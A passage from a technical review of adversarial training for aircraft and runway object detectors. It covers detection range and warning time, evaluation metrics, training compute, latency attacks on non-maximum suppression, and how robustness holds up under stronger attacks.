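where f is the focal length in pixels, b the wingspan and R the range. As an illustration, assume a focal length of 2,625 pixels and an intruder with a wingspan of 11 m. A detector that needs 10 pixels can find it at about 2,890 m. If adversarial training raised that minimum to 14 pixels, the range would fall to about 2,060 m. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the warning time would drop from 29 seconds to 21, a loss of about 8 seconds.

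Going from 10 pixels to 14 reduces both the range and the warning time by 29%, though the distances themselves depend on the camera. The 13.1 seconds of warning that Kapoor and colleagues calculate for the winged drone would fall to 9.4.

A sharper camera or a longer lens could restore the range by putting more pixels on the aircraft, but the camera adds processing time and the lens narrows the field of view. Enlarging the image given to an existing network may not work. When Levy Birkental and colleagues doubled the input size from 640 to 1,280 pixels without retraining, recall for small drones in clear images fell from 94.7% to 91.7%. The same change improved YOLO-RWY's runway detection, so the effect needs to be tested on each detector.

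### Scores that would reveal the loss

A score for a whole dataset can hide a drop in accuracy at long range because most of the images show closer aircraft. Only about 7% of AVOIDDS intruders are beyond 1 km. A detector that missed all of them could still have an overall recall of about 93%, higher than the ordinary YOLOv8's 90.7%. Tighter boxes around nearby aircraft could also raise mAP.5:.95 enough to offset distant misses.

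mAP can exaggerate a loss too, because a box only a few pixels out of place can fail the overlap test when the aircraft is tiny. mAP.5 then counts both a miss and a false alarm. With ViSafe's cameras, an error of three pixels is less than a tenth of a degree in direction, which would hardly matter to a pilot looking for the aircraft. At long range it makes more sense to accept a detection by the distance between the centres of the boxes.

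Recall by range would show the loss directly, provided the detectors have the same false-alarm rate. Smyers and colleagues also trained a YOLOv8 on a narrower set of images, from good weather around one airport. Beyond 500 m, it found 83.8% of intruders, compared with 81.8% for the main model, but its precision was 88.1% instead of 99.5%. Without avoidance, every encounter in their simulations would have ended in a near mid-air collision. With the narrower model 16.5% still did, compared with 14.3% with the main one.

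Even a fair comparison of detection scores may not predict safety. The main model had its lowest mAP under stratus cloud, 78.3 compared with 85.6 in clear weather, but near mid-air collisions were slightly less common under stratus, at 14.2% of encounters compared with 15.8%. Tests of adversarial training should therefore include whole encounters as well as single images.

False alarms are easier to judge per hour than per image. AirTrack produced 0.0018 false detections per image. At ten images per second, that is about 65 an hour from one camera, compared with about 400 without its false-alarm classifier and 3,550 for YOLOv5 with the simple tracker. One cloud or bird can trigger many successive detections, so there would be fewer separate alarms. If adversarial training made a detector report aircraft in empty sky, its false detections per hour would rise even if its recall did not change.

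The time to the first confirmed track combines misses and delay. Suppose that a system confirms an intruder after n successive detections, and that it finds the aircraft in each frame with probability p. The average number of frames it needs is

$$N = \frac{1-p^{\,n}}{p^{\,n}(1-p)}$$

If five consecutive detections are required at eight frames per second, the average wait is 0.9 seconds when p, the chance of detecting the aircraft in each frame, is 0.9. It is 2.1 seconds when p is 0.7 and 7.8 seconds when p is 0.5. The true wait may be longer because misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, for example while the aircraft passes in front of a hillside.

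Ghosh and colleagues use a related test, which counts an encounter as detected only if the system tracks the aircraft for at least three seconds before it comes within 2,000 feet (about 610 m). AirTrack detected 96.4% of encounters in time, and YOLOv5 with the simple tracker detected 88.7%. Adding the false-alarm classifier lowered AirTrack's single-image recall from 47.8% to 46.3% but raised the share of encounters it detected in time from 95.4% to 96.4%.

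## How much more does training cost?

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes up to 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. More efficient methods cut this to about double, and some come close to ordinary training, but they usually do so by using weaker attacks or shifting the computation elsewhere. Developers may have to repeat the extra computation each time they retrain.

### Counting passes through the network

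In an ordinary training step, the network processes an image (the forward pass), and the algorithm then works back through the layers to find how each weight should change (the backward pass). PGD-K needs K extra pairs of passes to build the attack before the pair that changes the weights. For N images and E epochs, an epoch being one run through the training set, the number of pairs is

$$P = N \times E \times (K+1)$$

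With the 14,433 training images of the first LARD dataset and the 300 epochs of the Lancaster run, ordinary training needs 4.3 million pairs of forward and backward passes, and PGD-10 raises this to about 48 million. On a graphics card that handles 100 images per second, the training time grows from 12 hours to five and a half days. The same elevenfold increase would turn the 73 hours that Smyers and colleagues spent training their ordinary intruder detector into about 33 days.

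The factor of K+1 is too high if the software skips computing weight changes during attack steps. A backward pass traces the error back through the layers and computes the weight changes, and these two parts take roughly equal compute. An attack step needs only the tracing. If the forward pass and each part of the backward pass take 1 unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes 3 units and a PGD-10 step takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, or about 7.7 times as much rather than 11.

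The number of passes also depends on the training recipe. Zhang and Wang keep the stronger of two attacks, which takes about three pairs of passes even when each attack has a single step. Adding an objectness attack raises this to four. Xu and colleagues need one fewer pair when they train on clean and altered images together, because they use the first pass over the clean image for both a weight update and the first attack step.

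Timings on real detectors agree with the arithmetic. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of removing hidden triggers from detectors, timed single training batches for FCOS, DINO and YOLOv5 on one H100 card. Generating the attacks took 85% to 99% of the time, compared with the 91% expected for PGD-10 under the K+1 rule. A batch therefore took about 7 to 100 times as long as it would have without the attacks.

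Developers also have to choose a perturbation budget and a weight for the altered images. Trying every combination of three values for each takes nine training runs, or about 50 days at five and a half days per run. The time required may help explain why so many published comparisons use one run of each detector.

### Larger images multiply the cost

Distant runways and aircraft shrink to a pixel or two unless the images are high-resolution. A convolutional network's computation grows with the number of pixels, so doubling the width and height makes every pass take about four times as much compute. PGD-10 training on the larger images therefore takes about 44 times as much compute as ordinary training on the smaller ones. AirTrack searches images of 2448 by 2048 pixels, which have 12 times as many pixels as a 640 by 640 image. PGD-10 training at that size would take about 135 times as much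 compute as ordinary training at 640 by 640.

Memory use grows in a similar way. The large model in *RT-DETRv4* (2025), a study of real-time detectors, used about 1.5 GiB per image in ordinary training, so a 24 GiB card can hold about 15 images. If memory use is proportional to the number of pixels, doubling the width and height of the images means the card can hold only three.

Small batches make batch normalisation less reliable, because each layer estimates its mean and standard deviation from fewer images. Developers can add up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights, but each layer still normalises one small batch at a time.

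Extra PGD steps add little to peak memory because the software can discard the intermediate values after each step. Some remedies for the weaknesses of one-step training do need more memory. Xu and colleagues rejected one of them, GradAlign, partly because it must keep the calculation of the input gradient in memory, which would have forced them to use smaller batches.

### Training times from recent studies

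The clearest recent timings come from a group at Tsinghua University, separate from the two runway groups. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained three detectors on the 118,287 training images of COCO with eight RTX 3090 cards:

| Detector | Whole-image attacks only | Patches and whole-image attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34 hours | 44 hours |
| FCOS | 26 hours | 38 hours |
| DN-DETR | 32 hours | 48 hours |

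Adding patches lengthened training by 29% to 50%. Li, Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the increase to choosing the patch locations, which their program did on the CPU instead of the GPUs.

These times are short because the method avoids a separate attack search. It reuses the gradients that training computes anyway, an idea called "free" adversarial training:

1. Place a patch at a random position near the centre of an object's box. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving one.
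2. Add a faint perturbation, of at most 4 grey levels, to the whole image.
3. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for the weights and for the pixels together.
4. Use the weight gradients to improve the detector and the pixel gradients to strengthen the patches and the faint perturbation.
5. Divide each patch into 64 squares and keep the half with the largest gradients, where a change does the most harm.
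6. Repeat with the same batch until the detector has used it eight times, then move to the next batch.

The algorithm divides the number of epochs by eight, so the total number of passes through the network stays the same as in ordinary training. A 48-epoch schedule therefore covers the dataset only six times. The attack is also weaker than a full search because it improves by only one step between weight updates. Taking ten separate attack steps before each update would increase Faster R-CNN's training time from 44 hours to as much as 20 days.

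Li, Zhu and colleagues say adversarial training needs compute comparable to ordinary training, but their timing table covers only two adversarial methods, with no ordinary training for comparison. As a rough comparison on the same type of card, ordinary training of the large model in *RT-DETRv4* took 152 card-hours, while training Faster R-CNN with whole-image attacks took 272, although the detectors and schedules differ. Training the RT-DETRv4 model with PGD-10 would take about 1,700 card-hours, or nearly nine days on eight cards.

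Their method also starts from a base network that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet, which the table leaves out. Li, Zhu and colleagues consider this training necessary for success. They excluded YOLO detectors because no adversarially trained base networks were available for them, and training one was beyond the scope of the study. A developer of a YOLO runway detector would have to do that training or go without it.

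### Six days of training for a worse detector

More computation does not guarantee a better detector. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, used patches of 100 by 100 pixels in the corner of a 416 by 416 image to hide objects elsewhere in the picture. They trained YOLOv2 on such patches in a short version, with 30 iterations to build each patch, and a long one with 2,000. The long version ran for almost six days. They then made new patches against each finished detector:

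| Training on PASCAL VOC | Clean mAP.5 | mAP.5 under patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Adversarial, 30 iterations per patch | 70.5 | 50.5 |
| Adversarial, 2,000 iterations per patch | 64.0 | 41.6 |
| Penalty on distant context, no patches | 76.1 | 64.8 |

Both adversarially trained detectors did worse than the ordinary one, even under attack, and the six-day run did worst. It may have done worst because it produced too few patches. If the card ran 30 iterations per second, each patch would take 67 seconds and six days would yield about 7,800 patches, fewer than half of the 16,551 training images usually used for PASCAL VOC. Saha and colleagues do not test this explanation.

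The method in the last row of the table uses no attacks in training. For each detected object, it calculates how much each part of the image's internal features affects the score, then penalises any influence from outside the object's box. Calculating this extra gradient takes far less computation than a search of 2,000 iterations. The method suits patches placed away from the object, such as a panel beside a runway, but there is less reason to expect it to help against a pattern on the runway itself.

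### Attacks that take seconds per image

PGD is cheap compared with some newer attacks. Winter and colleagues timed three on one TITAN RTX card, using everyday photographs. Applied once to the 14,433 runway images, they would take days:

| Attack | Effect | Time per image | Time for the runway set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | Changes object classes | 17 s | 2.8 days |
| OSFD | Causes errors of any kind | 44 s | 7.4 days |
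| CAA | Changes classes, using context | 84 s | 14 days |

All three attacks are designed to fool networks other than the ones used to build them, and EBAD and CAA each use several networks at once. High-resolution runway images could take longer to attack than these photographs. Eight cards could run the 44-second attack once over the training set in under a day, but repeating it in each of 300 epochs would take eight cards about nine months, or one card six years.

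Winter and colleagues therefore made their attacked images in advance and fine-tuned existing detectors on them, for 50 epochs with YOLOv3 and 20 with Faster R-CNN. Once the images exist, each epoch takes no more compute than an ordinary one, but the stored attacks do not adapt to the detector. YOLOv3 scored 73.5 on clean images after training on OSFD images, compared with 75.8 after the same fine-tuning on clean images.

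Attacking only some of the images would also save time. With a quarter of the runway set, the 44-second attack would take less than two days instead of a week. But Winter and colleagues found that attacking only a quarter of the images removed much of the robustness and raised clean accuracy only slightly, and they recommend attacking the whole set.

### Cheaper methods and what they sacrifice

With a single attack step, training needs two pairs of passes per image instead of 11, but it risks catastrophic overfitting to the one-step attack. Experiments by Xu and colleagues on PASCAL VOC show that this risk can depend heavily on the network. After plain adversarial training with one, two and three steps, Faster R-CNN averaged 7.4, 23.6 and 13.7 under attacks of one to ten steps, while YOLOv3 averaged 20.1, 21.7 and 20.1. For YOLOv3, three-step training took twice as many passes as one-step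 training without making the detector more robust, though the larger attack budget in three-step training may be partly responsible.

Starting from a detector already trained on clean images reduces the number of adversarial epochs. For example, 300 ordinary epochs followed by 50 epochs of PGD-10 take as much compute as 850 ordinary epochs, compared with 3,300 for PGD-10 throughout. Xu and colleagues used a clean-trained starting point because it made training converge faster. However, the starting network may already rely on fine details that attacks can easily alter, and 50 epochs may not be enough to change this. Li, Zhu and colleagues instead start with a base network that has already been adversarially trained.

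Sharing the attack work between objects matters most on a busy apron. Li, Zhu and colleagues describe an older patch method that uses t passes to choose a position and k passes to build the patch. Applied separately to n objects, it needs

$$n\,(t+k)$$

passes for every training step. With four candidate positions and ten attack steps, one runway needs 14 passes, while ten aircraft and vehicles need 140. Their own method needs one pair of passes however many objects the image contains, because a single backward pass gives the gradients for all the patches. *ARMOR* avoids the search altogether by training on random patches.

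A developer can also compute one perturbation and add it to every image. Winter and colleagues tried this with PhantomSponges, an attack that makes the detector produce large numbers of false boxes. The trained YOLOv3 still scored 74.1 on clean images but gained less robustness than detectors trained on image-specific attacks, because it had only one pattern to learn from.

Training fewer parameters saves less time than one might expect. The Lancaster runway network trains only its small scale-and-shift layers. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for driving cameras, takes about 10 hours on one Quadro 8000 card to train small networks that generate changes to a YOLO detector. These changes are "low-rank", meaning that two thin tables of numbers represent a large one. With a rank of 4, the changes to a 512-by-512 table of weights need 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144.

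Small changes like these reduce the memory needed for weight updates, but each attack step still requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network to compute gradients for the pixels. In the earlier count, PGD-10 used 23 units of computation per image, and only one of them went to computing weight changes. Freezing nearly all the weights would therefore reduce the total to about 22 units, or by 4%. The same change would reduce the computation in ordinary training by up to a third.

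Improving the loss is more time-efficient, because the attacks take up most of the training time. In tests on FCOS, DINO and YOLOv5, the extra defence loss typically added less than 0.2% to the time per batch. Feature alignment uses a frozen teacher network, which needs only a forward pass. In *RT-DETRv4*, a frozen teacher lengthened ordinary training by 9.3%.

*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) changes the training loss to give more weight to images in which the detector's boxes break the usual order of brightness between classes, such as people and cars. On infrared road scenes, an ordinary YOLOv8 scored 81.6 on clean images and 11.8 under a ten-step attack with a budget of 8. With Zhang and Wang's method, the scores were 65.8 and 55.9, and adding the weights raised them to 72.2 and 68.8. The weighting needs no additional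 attack steps because it uses boxes that the detector has already predicted. However, it requires several classes with a stable order of brightness, which a runway detector with one class would lack.

### Retraining for new airports and cameras

A detector may need retraining when it has to work at a new airport or with a new camera. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* that detectors can lose accuracy when the weather or capture device differs from those in the training images. Winter and colleagues consider it an open question whether robustness gained on one dataset carries over to different weather, lighting or sensors. Developers therefore cannot assume that a detector robust at one airport will be robust at another, even if its clean accuracy holds up.

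Suppose a company supports two cameras and retrains the detector for each four times a year. At five and a half days per run, PGD-10 training would take 44 days of processor time a year, compared with four days for ordinary training. A company with several graphics cards could manage this. Higher resolution or repeated tuning could make training take much longer.

Fine-tuning on images from the new airport alone would take less compute, but the detector might then do worse at the old ones. Fremont and colleagues saw this kind of decline when they continued training TaxiNet with extra images of a single runway crossing. Including images from the earlier airports reduces the risk, but the compute needed to generate attacks then grows with the total number of images.

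Attacked images may also stop being useful when the camera or software changes. Winter and colleagues tested an attack that lowered the mAP.5 of DETR, a transformer detector, from 80.3 to 13.2. When they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, the score recovered to 66.6. A software release that resizes images differently could weaken stored attacks in the same way, and the developer would have to make them again.

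Retesting adds computation, because white-box attacks depend on the detector's weights and must be regenerated when those weights change. Running EBAD, OSFD and CAA on the 2,221 synthetic test images from the Lancaster study would take about 3.7 days on one card. Developers would also have to repeat the ordinary tests of accuracy and closed-loop behaviour.

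## Does the trained detector run more slowly?

Adversarial training does not slow the detector. It changes the values of the network's weights but not their number or arrangement, so each image needs the same calculations as before. The system can slow down if developers try to recover accuracy with changes such as a larger network or higher-resolution images, or if it faces attacks designed to slow it. For a detector of approaching aircraft, a modest loss of detection range can reduce warning time far more than a severe slowdown would.

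### Timing a detector before and after training

In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) timed YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s with both ordinary and adversarially trained weights on clean images. Testing each model on four graphics processors and in two software formats gave 16 comparisons. The adversarially trained version was faster in 11 of them and slower in five, never by more than about 5%. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, YOLOv5s took 30.3 ms per image with ordinary weights and 30.1 ms with adversarially trained ones. Differences this small, in both directions, look like timing noise.

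Only the time for non-maximum suppression (NMS) could change, because it depends on how many boxes pass the confidence threshold. Lower confidence reduces that number and more false alarms increase it, but on clean images the number is normally too small for either effect to matter.

### What developers add to recover accuracy

A larger network can recover some accuracy but takes longer to run. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin, which is more powerful than the Orin NX. Their results imply about 3 ms per image for the smallest versions of YOLOv10 and YOLO26, and about 14 ms for the much larger RT-DETR-l. All three fit within the 33 ms between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera.

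Higher resolution can increase latency. Quadrupling the number of pixels would lengthen YOLOv8s's time per frame on the Orin NX from 18 ms to about 73 ms and reduce the frame rate from 55 to 14 per second.

Modules that stay in the finished detector also add time, unlike the Lancaster network's scale-and-shift layers, which merge into existing ones. RobustDet blends several sets of filters for each image, but the blending takes little computation. A layer of 3×3 filters with 256 input and 256 output channels has about 590,000 weights. Blending two sets takes about 1.2 million multiplications, while applying the result to a 38×38 grid takes about 850 million. RobustDet's discriminator probably adds more computation than the blending, since it is a separate network that must process every image. Reading the extra filters from memory takes time too, so only timing the detector on the target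 computer would show the total delay.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes TrackShield, a defence for trackers, the software that links detections from frame to frame. TrackShield limits how many detections and tracks the tracker compares. It adds a measured 1.0 to 1.2 ms per frame on a Jetson AGX Orin. Under an attack, it cut tracking time from 139.9 ms to 6.3 ms.

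### How false boxes slow NMS

A latency attack is meant to delay the detector's answer, usually by filling the image with phantom objects so that thousands of candidate boxes pass the confidence threshold and reach NMS. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) built one perturbation that works on many images and preserves the detections of real objects, which makes the attack harder to notice.

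Of the four tasks that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) list for NMS in *Overload*, calculating the overlap between pairs of boxes causes the trouble. For n boxes, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Comparing every pair among 1,000 boxes takes about 500,000 comparisons. For 10,000 boxes, it takes about 50 million, or about 100 times as many.

The number of comparisons also depends on how much the boxes overlap. If 5,000 candidates cluster around ten objects, software that skips deleted boxes makes at most about 50,000 comparisons, because it keeps one box per object and deletes that box's neighbours. If none of the 5,000 overlap, the software deletes nothing and makes about 12.5 million comparisons. Phantom Sponges therefore shrinks its false boxes to reduce their overlap.

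### Training a detector to ignore phantom objects

Wang and colleagues developed Underload, a form of adversarial training that aims to keep phantom boxes out of NMS. It attacks the objectness loss during training, because that loss penalises a high score on empty background. If an attack raises an empty box's score from 0.01 to 0.90, the penalty rises from 0.01 to 2.30. Wang and colleagues found that the detector's outputs under the Overload attack had a cosine similarity of between 0.875 and 0.95 with its outputs under an attack on objectness, where 1 means that the outputs point in the same direction. The similarity was only between 0 and 0.2 when they compared Overload with an attack on the class loss.

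Underload also concentrates on the background, where Wang and colleagues found that phantoms appear first and need smaller pixel changes. The training has five steps:

1. Start from a detector already trained on ordinary images, and calculate how many boxes the chosen computer can process in time.
2. Place a mask over each labelled object, so that the attack can change only the background.
3. Build an attack on the objectness loss with four PGD steps and a budget of 1 grey level.
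4. Adjust the weights to lower the full detection loss on the altered images.
5. After a set number of epochs, count the boxes that reach NMS under attack. If there are too many, shrink the masks and train again from the original weights.

The published pseudocode repeats the loop while the count is below the limit, but the accompanying explanation implies the opposite. The steps above follow the explanation.

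The limit depends on the hardware. Small onboard processors spend most of the extra time calculating overlaps, while fast desktop cards spend it moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor. Wang and colleagues model the NMS time for C boxes as

$$T_{\text{NMS}} = aC^2 + bC$$

where a depends on the speed of the overlap calculation and b on the speed of data transfer. For a deadline T and a network time T_net, the largest permitted count is

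$$C_{\max} = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 4a\,(T - T_{\text{net}})}}{2a}$$

The published solution has a minus sign inside the square root and omits the first b, so it gives no real answer for many realistic values. In an invented example, a deadline of 33.3 ms and a network that needs 18 ms leave 15.3 ms for NMS. If a is 0.000004 ms and b is 0.002 ms, the limit is about 1,720 boxes. A slower computer has a larger a, which lowers the limit, so the detector may need smaller masks and another round of training.

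The mask also helps with faint aircraft. An attack that can alter only the sky can close a brightness gap between aircraft and sky of at most one perturbation budget, compared with two if it can alter both.

### Clean and robust accuracy for each YOLO version

Wang and colleagues tested Underload against Overload, Phantom Sponges and Daedalus, an older attack that fills the output with false boxes. They used PASCAL VOC, COCO and BDD, a collection of driving scenes with many small vehicles and pedestrians. Each pair of mAP.5 scores in the table runs from ordinary training to Underload, and YOLOv3t is their label for the YOLOv3 model:

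| Detector | Images | Clean | Daedalus | Phantom Sponges | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3t | VOC | 55.8 → 48.5 | 2.4 → 42.8 | 5.4 → 41.3 | 5.2 → 33.3 |
| YOLOv3t | COCO | 36.5 → 25.8 | 0.2 → 19.3 | 9.7 → 18.8 | 4.1 → 18.7 |
| YOLOv3t | BDD | 30.4 → 18.3 | 0.1 → 16.1 | 0.2 → 15.6 | 0.4 → 16.8 |
| YOLOv5s | VOC | 73.3 → 68.9 | 12.8 → 50.3 | 7.5 → 61.3 | 4.5 → 53.3 |
| YOLOv5s | COCO | 51.3 → 43.6 | 15.1 → 33.4 | 8.8 → 36.9 | 7.9 → 36.7 |
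| YOLOv5s | BDD | 50.7 → 34.6 | 6.4 → 28.8 | 7.6 → 25.1 | 4.7 → 26.5 |
| YOLOv8s | VOC | 82.5 → 72.6 | 18.8 → 69.7 | 6.8 → 66.1 | 7.7 → 66.5 |
| YOLOv8s | COCO | 57.7 → 45.7 | 16.1 → 43.6 | 10.9 → 42.3 | 20.1 → 42.0 |
| YOLOv8s | BDD | 53.4 → 39.3 | 2.6 → 33.2 | 3.5 → 36.5 | 5.7 → 36.0 |

The detectors lost 6% to 13% of their clean score on VOC but 26% to 40% on BDD. BDD's driving scenes resemble intruder detection more closely because they also have small objects against a large background.

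Masking the objects helped much less on BDD than on VOC. On VOC, YOLOv5s scored 68.9 on clean images with Underload and 57.7 with Zhang and Wang's method, a gain of 11.2 points. On BDD, the scores were 34.6 and 34.0, a gain of only 0.6. A likely reason is that small objects have small masks, so the attack can still change almost the whole image.

These losses are also large for a budget of 1 grey level, so a small budget alone does not guarantee a small loss. When trained with Zhang and Wang's method at that budget, EfficientDet lost only 3% to 5% of its clean score on COCO, but YOLOv5s lost 21% on both VOC and COCO in tests by Wang and colleagues. This comparison assumes that Wang and colleagues used the same budget for every method.

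The test attacks were much stronger than the training attacks. For the test attacks, Wang and colleagues limited the overall size of the change rather than the change at each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the images are 640 by 640, their usual limit corresponds to a typical change of about 16 grey levels. Some phantoms first appeared in the grey padding around the picture, which an attacker working through a real camera could not alter.

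### The recovery from 13 to 43 frames per second

Wang and colleagues report that Underload raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on the Jetson Orin NX, cutting the time per image from 77 ms to 23 ms. They do not say which detector they measured, but 23 ms matches the slowest of the three YOLO generations after training. The other two took 13 and 17 ms.

Their supplementary timings name the detectors. These are for versions converted with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up networks on its own processors:

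| Detector | Computer | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, Overload attack | Underload, Overload attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Orin NX | 19.2 ms | 87.7 ms | 19.9 ms |
| YOLOv5s | Xavier NX | 30.8 ms | 418.5 ms | 31.0 ms |
| YOLOv8s | Orin NX | 18.2 ms | 21.7 ms | 18.1 ms |
| YOLOv8s | Xavier NX | 42.2 ms | 45.7 ms | 40.3 ms |

The attack made YOLOv5s more than four times slower on the Orin NX but the newer YOLOv8s only 19% slower. On VOC, the same kind of attack cut the accuracy of YOLOv8s from 82.5 to 7.7. Adversarial training was therefore far more useful for protecting YOLOv8s's accuracy than its speed.

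Monteuuis and colleagues, in *Latency NMS Attacks*, tested four published attacks under realistic conditions and found that they did not produce the claimed slowdowns. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the results depend partly on how many candidates each YOLO version can send to NMS. YOLOv5 can send about 25,000 and YOLOv8 about 8,000, so YOLOv8 has about a tenth as many possible pairs. The attacks also failed to transfer between YOLO versions, so an attacker would need to know the exact model.

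Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of deadline. Monteuuis and colleagues asked whether attacks could push latency past deadlines of 100 to 500 ms, while Wang and colleagues set a deadline of 33 ms. A detector that takes 87.7 ms meets the 100 ms deadline but misses the 33 ms one. At 418.5 ms, the older Xavier NX would miss most deadlines in either study.

Limiting the number of boxes is a simpler defence than retraining, but the limit has to come before the overlap calculation. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the cap on final detections from 300 to 10, which reduced the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. As the survey points out, this cap applies after NMS has finished, so it does not reduce NMS's work. Keeping only the 300 highest-scoring candidates before NMS would leave at most 44,850 pairs to compare, rather than about 312 million for 25,000 candidates. A runway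 detector rarely needs more than a few boxes, so this cap would reduce accuracy little on clean images. Under attack, high-scoring phantoms could still push the real runway out of the top 300.

### Do detectors without NMS avoid the problem?

Detectors without NMS avoid the slowdown themselves, but a flood of false boxes can still slow the tracker that uses their output. Wang and colleagues timed DETR and RT-DETR on images with up to 100 objects and found little change in running time, though they did not attack these detectors. In *TrackFlood*, the running times of YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR stayed within 1% of normal under attack.

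The tracker compares every new detection with every aircraft or vehicle that it already follows. Ten detections and ten tracks make 100 comparisons, and 60 detections and 40 tracks make 2,400. False tracks also persist for up to 30 frames in the trackers tested, so the load can build up. With ByteTrack, a common tracker, the total time for detection and tracking rose as follows:

| Detector | Budget 8 | Budget 32 | Frames over 33 ms at budget 32 |
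|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-n | 1.18× | 3.10× | 0% |
| YOLOv10-n | 1.47× | 6.90× | 62% |
| RT-DETR-l | 1.09× | 1.90× | 26% |

At a budget of 8, no frame missed the deadline. OC-SORT, a tracker that spends more time on these comparisons, took 13.5 times as long with YOLOv10-n at a budget of 32 and missed every deadline. The slowdown was greatest in crowded driving scenes and smallest in sparse ones, which suggests a tracker would be easier to overload on a busy apron than in an empty sky.

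Some trackers have little time to spare even without an attack. BoT-SORT first spends about 12 to 21 ms correcting for camera movement, regardless of how many objects are present. AirTrack also aligns successive frames, so an aircraft may have less time to process a large number of detections than the ByteTrack results suggest.

These attacks assume an attacker who knows the detector fully and can change pixels between the camera and the network, for example through a compromised camera driver. Gu and colleagues tested caps on the number of detections as a defence, but not adversarial training. A cap of five detections per frame reduced the slowdown with YOLO26-n from 1.17 to 1.03 times, but kept only 67% of the boxes found in clean driving scenes. The loss would probably be smaller in flight, where five intruders at once are rare. The kind of training Wang and colleagues used might also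 reduce the load on the tracker, since it removes phantom detections before they leave the detector.

### What a lower frame rate costs in flight

At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, an intruder comes 7.7 m closer between frames at 13 frames per second and 2.3 m closer at 43. If the system needs five consecutive detections to confirm a track, confirmation takes 0.38 seconds at the lower rate and 0.12 seconds at the higher one. The slowdown adds 0.27 seconds, during which the intruder comes about 27 m closer.

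Losing detection range shortens the warning time much more. When the minimum detectable aircraft size increases from 10 pixels to 14, the warning time at the same closing speed falls by about 8 seconds, roughly 30 times the delay from the lower frame rate.

The frame rate matters more when the detector misses some frames. By the earlier formula for consecutive detections, the average times to confirm a track are:

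| Chance of detection in each frame | 43 frames per second | 13 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 s | 0.38 s |
| 90% | 0.16 s | 0.53 s |
| 70% | 0.38 s | 1.27 s |
| 50% | 1.44 s | 4.77 s |

Losing both accuracy and speed therefore delays confirmation more than either loss would alone. If a detector's chance of detection falls from 90% to 50% and its frame rate falls from 43 to 13 frames per second, confirmation takes 4.6 seconds longer. Runs of misses are more likely at high frame rates, so the faster detector's advantage may be smaller than the table indicates.

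This comparison supports accepting somewhat slower detection to recover range. Raising the resolution by 40% in each direction would make an aircraft that was 10 pixels across 14 pixels across. It would also roughly double the network's computation, so a processing time of 23 ms would become about 45 ms. Five detections would then take 0.23 seconds instead of 0.12, but the system could regain up to 8 seconds of warning if the camera supplies the extra detail and the detector works as well at the new resolution.

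## Does robustness hold against stronger attacks?

Robustness often shrinks under a stronger attack, sometimes to almost nothing. A detector's score under attack is an upper limit on its robustness, because an attacker could use a stronger attack than the one tested. RobustDet, which seemed to keep nearly all its clean accuracy, fell from 41.5 to 0.7 mAP.5 under attack when other researchers changed a single setting. Neither aviation study tested its detectors hard enough to rule out a similar drop.

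### The step size that broke RobustDet

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attacked RobustDet using its developers' code and trained weights, with the same budget of 8 grey levels. Earlier tests of adversarially trained detectors had used PGD steps as large as the whole budget. Li, Chen and Hu took 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget.

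The step size limits which images an attack can reach. An attack that starts from the original image and moves in steps of 8 can change a pixel only by −8, 0 or +8. Steps of 2 allow nine values from −8 to +8, so the attack can reach far more images.

RobustDet relies on its discriminator to detect an attacked image and choose suitable filters. The discriminator detected only large changes, and attacks made in several small steps evaded it. The detector then presumably processed the attacked image with filters meant for clean ones. In the table, RobustDet's scores on attacked images are slightly below those of an ordinary SSD, so its high clean score is not evidence that a detector can be made robust with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

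| Detector, tested on PASCAL VOC | Clean mAP.5 | Class attack | Location attack | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| RobustDet (built on SSD) | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| SSD, trained on total-loss attacks | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| SSD, Zhang and Wang's method | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| Ordinary Faster R-CNN | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on total-loss attacks | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
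| The same, with a robust base network | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |

Zhang and Wang's method kept some robustness, but its advantage over a simpler method disappeared. In their own tests, training on the stronger of two attacks recovered 9.3 points more clean mAP than attacking the total loss. Here, the difference on SSD was half a point.

The last row shows a larger improvement. Li, Chen and Hu started from a base network already adversarially trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned the whole detector on attacked images. Faster R-CNN lost 13% of its clean score instead of 27%, and its score under the class attack rose from 19.0 to 32.2. They also changed the optimiser and gave the base network a smaller learning rate, so the base network may not account for the whole gain.

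### Attacks on a single loss

On the adversarially trained detectors in the table, attacks on the location loss did about half as much damage as attacks on the class loss. A study that uses only location attacks could therefore report a robust score 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as one that uses class attacks.

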